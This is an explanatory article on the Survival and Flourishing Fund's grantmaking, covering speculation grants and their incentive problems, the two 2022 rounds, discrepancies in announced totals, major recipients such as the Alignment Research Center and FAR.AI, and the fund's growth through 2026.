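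The low recommendations are weak evidence against the education grants, because the Recommenders were choosing for a fund devoted to long-term survival and flourishing, and Aaronson had deliberately looked for grants outside that focus. After reading about his grants on his blog, a family foundation offered $250,000, more than his whole SFF budget, for one more organisation in the same area.

Aaronson asked for a new set of proposals for that grant. Daniel Paleka, a reader, objected that gifted students in the United States already had many opportunities and that the money would do more good almost anywhere else. Aaronson replied that the foundation could give only to US-registered charities, but that these charities could work in any country. He also knew of American programmes that he considered badly underfunded.

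### Could Speculators gain from harmful projects?

On 3 December 2022 Critch announced the programme on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*. Many organisations had been asking SFF for fast funding. There were still about 20 Speculators, but their combined budget had risen from $4 million to about $10 million. Tallinn had decided to double the budgets after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Doubling would have raised the total to only $8 million, so some of the rest may have come from settling the first impact futures.

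A commenter argued that the incentives could encourage Speculators to fund harmful projects. If a grant's first-dollar value can never fall below zero, a Speculator who wants a bigger budget might fund a project that will probably do harm but has, say, a 10% chance of looking far more valuable in the next round than all the other speculation grants combined. The incentive is stronger if the other Speculators refuse, because the one who funds the project then gets the whole reward. The commenter feared that this would worsen the "unilateralist's curse", the tendency for a group whose members can each act alone to do whatever its most optimistic member favours.

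The commenter had also co-written *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, which makes the same argument about any market that pays for good results after they happen. People in such a market profit when a project turns out well and pay nothing when it does damage. As of April 2026, nobody had replied to the objection in the Forum thread.

The version of the formula that SFF published in 2025 supports the central premise. It has no negative values, so a useless grant and a disastrous one both score zero, and each costs the Speculator only the amount of the grant.

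A Speculator can earn a huge reward even though each dollar's value is limited to $1, because the best dollar in the round sets the scale for the rest. In a hypothetical round, one Speculator grants $50,000 to a risky project, the others grant $1.95 million in total, and Tallinn sets a settlement budget of $2 million. The Speculator loses $50,000 of budget if the project fails, but if it succeeds, the reward depends on how far it outperforms the other grants.

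| Value per dollar, compared with the other grants | Share of settlement budget | Reward | Average reward at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5% | $98,000 | $9,800 |
| 13 times | 25% | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| 100 times | 72% | $1,439,000 | $143,900 |

In the last row, the project's $50,000 counts in full while the other $1.95 million counts as $19,500. The bet is bad if the project is worth 2 times as much per dollar as the other grants, breaks even at 13 times and gains a lot at 100. So the objection holds only when one grant is worth far more per dollar than the others, which the commenter had assumed.

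Whether a Speculator can profit from funding a reckless project also depends on how the Recommenders judge it. A reckless project that happened to turn out well could score highly if they go by results, but if they count the risk it took, it should score near zero and the Speculator's bet fails. The evaluation usually comes within months, often before anyone can know the results, so the Recommenders rely largely on their own forecasts. This makes it harder to profit from luck, but a Speculator could still profit from a project whose dangers the Recommenders overlooked.

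Several features of the programme weaken the incentive. Speculators can't keep or sell their budgets, and SFF expects them to tell one another about their decisions. A badly rated grant can hurt a Speculator's reputation, and SFF can change the settlement rules or ignore a recommendation. Aaronson's grants also show that some Speculators care about things other than a bigger budget. But under the formula, a Speculator loses no more budget for a harmful grant than for a useless one. Allowing negative first-dollar values, similar to the negative values Mowshowitz had proposed for the main rounds, would change this.

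### From fast money to a condition of entry

By February 2025 SFF had about 40 Speculators with a combined budget of about $20 million. Eighteen had agreed to let SFF publish their names. They included Critch, Habryka, Mowshowitz and David Krueger, whose research group SFF had funded in 2021. Another was Roman Yampolskiy, whose Louisville laboratory had received one of the first speculation grants.

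The purpose of the grants also changed. In early 2023 they were still an optional way to get money sooner, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement*. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) was the first to require every applicant to request one. Recommenders had to at least skim each application with a speculation grant, and could ignore the others. Speculators had about two weeks after the application deadline to make grants that would count for the round.

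The Speculators thus became a first filter for the Recommenders. Mowshowitz had wanted paid staff for this, but SFF relied on volunteers whose future budgets depended partly on their choices.

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund still guarantees consideration in a round only to applicants that have received a speculation grant. The standard application form now requests one automatically. Recommenders can add applications that no Speculator has funded, but they rarely do, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant.

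## The two rounds of 2022: one funder and new AI safety groups

Each of the two 2022 rounds had only one Funder, Jaan Tallinn. Jed McCaleb and the Casey and Family Foundation had also taken part in 2021, but they supplied only $993,000 of that year's $19.4 million, so the budget barely changed without them. Tallinn's published grants total $18.37 million for 2021 and $18.14 million for 2022.

The recipients changed much more. Of the 59 in 2022, 45 had received nothing from the 2021 rounds, and they got 69% of the money. Seven of them had received grants in 2019 or 2020, and the other 38 were new to SFF's lists. Only the Topos Institute received grants in both halves of 2022, compared with six groups in 2021.

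There were five Recommenders in 2022-H1 and six in 2022-H2. Three of the six agreed to let the Survival and Flourishing Fund name them: Nick Hay, Alyssa Vance and Scott Garrabrant. None of these three was among the named Recommenders of 2021.

### Why the totals don't match the lists

SFF's announced totals for 2022 differ from the sums of its grant lists, in opposite directions.

| | 2022-H1 | 2022-H2 |
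|---|---|---|
| Estimate | $5–10 million | About $8 million |
| Announced total | $8.063 million | $10 million |
| Sum of the listed grants | $8.588 million | $9.549 million |
| Number of grants | 32 | 28 |
| Early money within that sum | $600,000 | $664,000 |

The early money is the part of each recommendation that a speculation grant had already covered. In 2022-H1, subtracting all $600,000 of it from the list's total leaves $7.988 million, which is $75,000 less than SFF announced. One of the early grants, to 1Day Sooner, was exactly $75,000. SFF did not explain the difference, but it probably announced only the money still to be paid and forgot to subtract that grant.

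The same subtraction gives $8.885 million for 2022-H2, which doesn't match the announced $10 million. SFF may have rounded the listed total of $9.549 million up to $10 million, or it may have counted grants that it left off the list. The two announced totals therefore seem to measure different things. The second round was 24% larger than the first by the announced totals, but 11% larger by the listed grants.

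A February 2026 copy of SFF's homepage, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*, gives a third figure for 2022, $16 million. The rows for that year in SFF's own combined table of grants add up to about $18.2 million. The lower figure matches the first round's announced $8.063 million plus the second round's estimate of $8 million, so someone may have used the estimate by mistake. Leaving out the early money would explain the gap less well, because it would give about $16.9 million.

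The lists also omit some money that Tallinn paid. Ten recipients of speculation grants totaling $860,000 appear in neither table, and five others kept early grants larger than their 2022-H1 recommendations. Including these sums brings the 2022 total to about $19.1 million, almost the same as in 2021.

### The largest grants

The six largest recipients got 50% of the listed money in 2022-H1 and 56% in 2022-H2.

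| Round | Recipient | Amount | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022-H1 | Redwood Research | $1,274,000 | Researched AI safety |
| 2022-H1 | Alpenglow Group | $908,000 | Advised British policymakers on extreme risks |
| 2022-H1 | Nonlinear | $599,000 | Helped start and fund AI safety projects |
| 2022-H1 | Language Model Safety Fund | $582,000 | Supported safety work on language models |
| 2022-H1 | 1Day Sooner | $500,000 | Campaigned for trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines |
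| 2022-H1 | Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute | $461,000 | Built tools for forecasting and estimation |
| 2022-H2 | Alignment Research Center (ARC) | $2,179,000 | Researched how to align AI with human interests |
| 2022-H2 | Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,000,000 | Ran LessWrong and an office for people working on AI safety |
| 2022-H2 | Topos Institute | $653,000 | Applied mathematics to problems including AI safety |
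| 2022-H2 | AI Impacts | $546,000 | Studied how AI might develop |
| 2022-H2 | Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) | $524,000 | Researched AI safety |
| 2022-H2 | Pronatalist.org | $482,000 | Campaigned for higher birth rates |

ARC's grant was the largest of the four rounds by more than $750,000 and took 23% of the money in 2022-H2.

SFF's combined table lists 44 funded projects for 2021. In 2022 SFF made 60 grants, and the average fell from about $440,000 to about $302,000. Zvi Mowshowitz had complained in 2021 that there was too much money for the number of good applicants. The smaller average suggests that the shortage of good applicants was easing, but the Recommenders had changed, and the 2022 list includes several token recommendations of $5,000.

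### What the new AI groups became

Redwood Research and ARC began in 2021, and FAR in 2022. Each was less than two years old when SFF first recommended a grant to it.

ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had worked on AI alignment at OpenAI. The centre looked for alignment techniques that developers could use in existing machine learning systems and that would still work in much more capable ones. Open Philanthropy, another large donor to AI safety, made a grant to the centre in March 2022 and later gave it $1.25 million over two years. Tallinn's recommended grant from a single SFF round was larger than the two-year grant.

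Beth Barnes, a Recommender in 2021-H2, led a team at ARC that tested whether AI models had dangerous abilities. In 2023-H1 SFF recommended $3.247 million for this team, more than it had recommended for the whole centre a few months earlier. The team then became a separate organisation, Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR). In its 2026 main round, SFF recommended $775,000 for METR, plus up to $1.426 million if METR raised money from other donors.

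Funding for FAR, now called FAR.AI, grew even more relative to its first SFF grant. It received two recommendations totaling $3.09 million in 2023-H1. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports more than $30 million in funding commitments during 2025, almost 60 times the 2022 grant. The main supporters included SFF, Schmidt Sciences, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

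Some smaller grants also went to groups that later grew. The Oxford China Policy Lab had the lowest recommendation in 2022-H2, $10,000, and kept the $13,645 it had already received as a speculation grant. In 2026 SFF recommended about $1.6 million for it, including a matching pledge. These examples show that SFF found some successful groups early, but not how much it contributed to their success, since they had other donors. Successful groups are also easier to find than those that stopped growing.

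### Did AI get a larger share?

SFF did not sort its grants by cause, so any count requires some judgement. A narrow count includes only groups whose own work was mainly AI research, policy or training, or support for such work. On this count, AI received $5.1 million in 2021 (27% of the total) and $7 million in 2022 (39%). Without the grant to ARC, the 2022 amount would have been slightly lower than the 2021 amount.

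A broader count adds four recipients that had wider missions but were also important to AI safety: LessWrong and its successor Lightcone, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Topos. On this count, AI's share fell from 56% in 2021 to 50% in 2022, mainly because the Long-Term Future Fund received $2.09 million in 2021 and nothing in 2022. So SFF gave more directly to groups working on AI and less to a fund that would pass money on to them, but the total for AI did not clearly rise.

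The balance had changed much more by 2025. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) puts AI's share at about $29 million out of $34.33 million. About $2.5 million went to biosecurity, and the rest went to causes such as fertility, longevity and forecasting.

### Grants outside AI

The 2022 lists are unusually varied for a fund known for AI safety. Some of the grants went to institutions and public debate:

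- The Center for Election Science, which promotes approval voting, where voters can support as many candidates as they like, received $437,000.
- The Charter Cities Institute received $261,000, up from $137,000 in 2021-H1.
- The Constructive Dialogue Institute, which helps people talk across political divides, received $196,000.
- The Unite America Institute, which works on electoral reform, received $68,000.

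Several other grants supported changes to how science works. Convergent Research, which sets up small organisations to tackle particular scientific bottlenecks, received $389,000. The Social Science Prediction Platform at the University of Toronto, where researchers forecast the results of studies, received $346,000.

Mowshowitz had found no prediction-market project to fund in 2021, but in 2022-H1 SFF recommended $343,000 for Manifold Markets, a website where people bet on future events with play money. The Long-Term Future Fund had already granted its founders, Stephen Grugett, James Grugett and Austin Chen, $200,000 in February 2022 for four months' work (Bergal, 2023).

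Two earlier recipients got much less in 2022 than in 2021. The recommendation for ALLFED fell from $979,000 in 2021-H2 to $427,000 in 2022-H2, and the one for Generation Pledge fell from $291,000 in 2021-H1 to $70,000 in 2022-H1. The tables don't show whether they asked for less or the Recommenders valued them less.

### An asterisk for dissent

In 2022, SFF published disputed grants as "controversial" and marked each with an asterisk for every Recommender who wanted to disown it publicly. In 2021-H1, Recommenders had been able to veto a grant's publication.

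The $100,000 grant to the Earth Law Center, which seeks legal rights for rivers, oceans and other parts of nature, is the only one in the two rounds with an asterisk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did not identify the Recommender or give a reason. The center had received $30,000 in 2019, and Tallinn supported it again in 2023-H2 with $24,000, without an asterisk.

The asterisk solved one problem with the veto by letting readers see both the grant and the objection. But it didn't affect the amount, or show how strongly the Recommender objected and whether the others were enthusiastic or merely silent. SFF's combined table of all rounds lists the Earth Law Center's $100,000 with no mark.

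Recommenders have rarely used the asterisk, but they still used it in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) has two asterisks beside Ovelle Bio, recommended for $667,000, and one beside Zig Zag Technology, recommended for $30,000.

### The largest recipients over four rounds

The following totals for 2021 and 2022, in thousands of dollars, come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's combined table and announcements.

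| Recipient | 2021-H1 | 2021-H2 | 2022-H1 | 2022-H2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and Lightcone | 1,055 | 880 | – | 1,000 | 2,935 |
| Alpenglow Group | 1,013 | 885 | 908 | – | 2,806 |
| Alignment Research Center | – | – | – | 2,179 | 2,179 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 675 | 1,417 | – | – | 2,092 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | 1,207 | – | – | 450 | 1,657 |
| ALLFED | 175 | 979 | – | 427 | 1,581 |
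| Topos Institute | – | 450 | 397 | 653 | 1,500 |

These seven received 39% of the $37.5 million on the four lists. None appears in every round. Lightcone and Alpenglow were the top two, each with three grants of roughly $1 million, and ARC came third with a single grant.

The table's order depends on treating LessWrong and Lightcone as one recipient and counting only money meant for each group's own work. If the table instead ranked the charities that received the money, the Centre for Effective Altruism would come first with about $5.5 million, because it accepted the grants for Alpenglow, the Long-Term Future Fund and, in 2021-H2, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Center for Applied Rationality would come second with about $4.8 million, because it also accepted the grants for LessWrong, Lightcone and two smaller projects.

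### A flat budget in a changing field

Tallinn's giving across all channels also grew little. In 2022 he made $23 million in endpoint grants, up from the $22 million that *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* reported for the previous year. His minimum under the ether pledge rose to $19.9 million, but he was already giving more than that.

SFF's budget therefore can't explain any growth in AI safety between 2021 and 2022. Its rise from about $5.4 million in 2020 to $19.4 million in 2021 could have contributed, since it came just as Redwood and ARC were starting. But SFF first gave those two groups grants in 2022, so it did not pay for their launch. Its money may have helped them expand, and the prospect of such grants may have encouraged other people to start groups, but the grant lists aren't enough to test either possibility.

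Other donors were paying for people to enter the field. Bergal's list includes $316,000 in June 2022 for SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that paired promising researchers with mentors in AI alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund also spent $72,000 on a retreat for winners of a contest on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. ARC had posed the problem and run the contest. The new organisations and training programmes thus drew on several donors at once, and a grant from one could make another's money more useful.

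The FTX Future Fund, one of the largest donors, collapsed during the second round. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had been financing the fund, which had promised well over $100 million that year for work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term concerns. The fund's staff resigned as FTX failed, and the exchange filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Many groups lost money they had been counting on.

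Applications had closed on 30 August, and SFF planned to distribute the money by the end of November. The round ended about $2 million above its estimate, but SFF did not connect this with FTX, and earlier rounds had also exceeded their estimates. The only documented response to the collapse was Tallinn's decision to double the Speculators' budgets. The next round, 2023-H1, distributed $21 million against an estimate of $10 million. This is consistent with an effort to replace some of the lost funding, but SFF gave no reason for that increase either.

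### After 2022

SFF's budget began growing again in 2023. The yearly totals that Longterm Wiki recorded from SFF's homepage in February 2026 often differ from the sums of the amounts announced for each round.

| Year | Homepage | Round announcements |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $2 million | $2.0 million |
| 2020 | $5 million | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $20 million | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $16 million | $18.1 million |
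| 2023 | $33 million | $42.3 million |
| 2024 | $41 million | $24.0 million |
| 2025 | $35 million | $34.9 million |

The 2023 figures differ because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) included $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose largest Funder was Tallinn, in its announcement at his request. Without those grants, the rounds total $32.7 million, which matches the homepage. The homepage figure for 2024 is higher, probably because it includes grants from SFF's new Initiative Committee, a small group that chooses recipients without taking applications. The committee's grants that year included $4 million to the Canadian AI institute Mila.

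The 2025 total is also uncertain because about $9.7 million of it was in matching pledges, which recipients would get only if they raised money elsewhere. SFF hoped these pledges would make recipients less dependent on its funding.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added three themed rounds to its main round and expected to distribute $20–40 million in total. The main round alone came to $63.64 million. That was more than twice the top of the $14–28 million estimate for that round and 1.7 times the total for all four rounds of 2021 and 2022.

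Most of the increase over 2025 came from a second Funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. His share of the published recommendations totals about $29 million. Tallinn's share, including matching pledges, totals about $34 million, close to what he provided in 2025. Moskovitz's largest recommended grant was $3.01 million for Lightcone.

The two donors are backing a second programme that uses the S-Process, Lightcone Commons. Oliver Habryka announced it in 2026, with initial money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the programme aims to run four rounds a year and to take less of applicants' and evaluators' time. Its first round closed to applications on 23 August, with recommendations due two months later.
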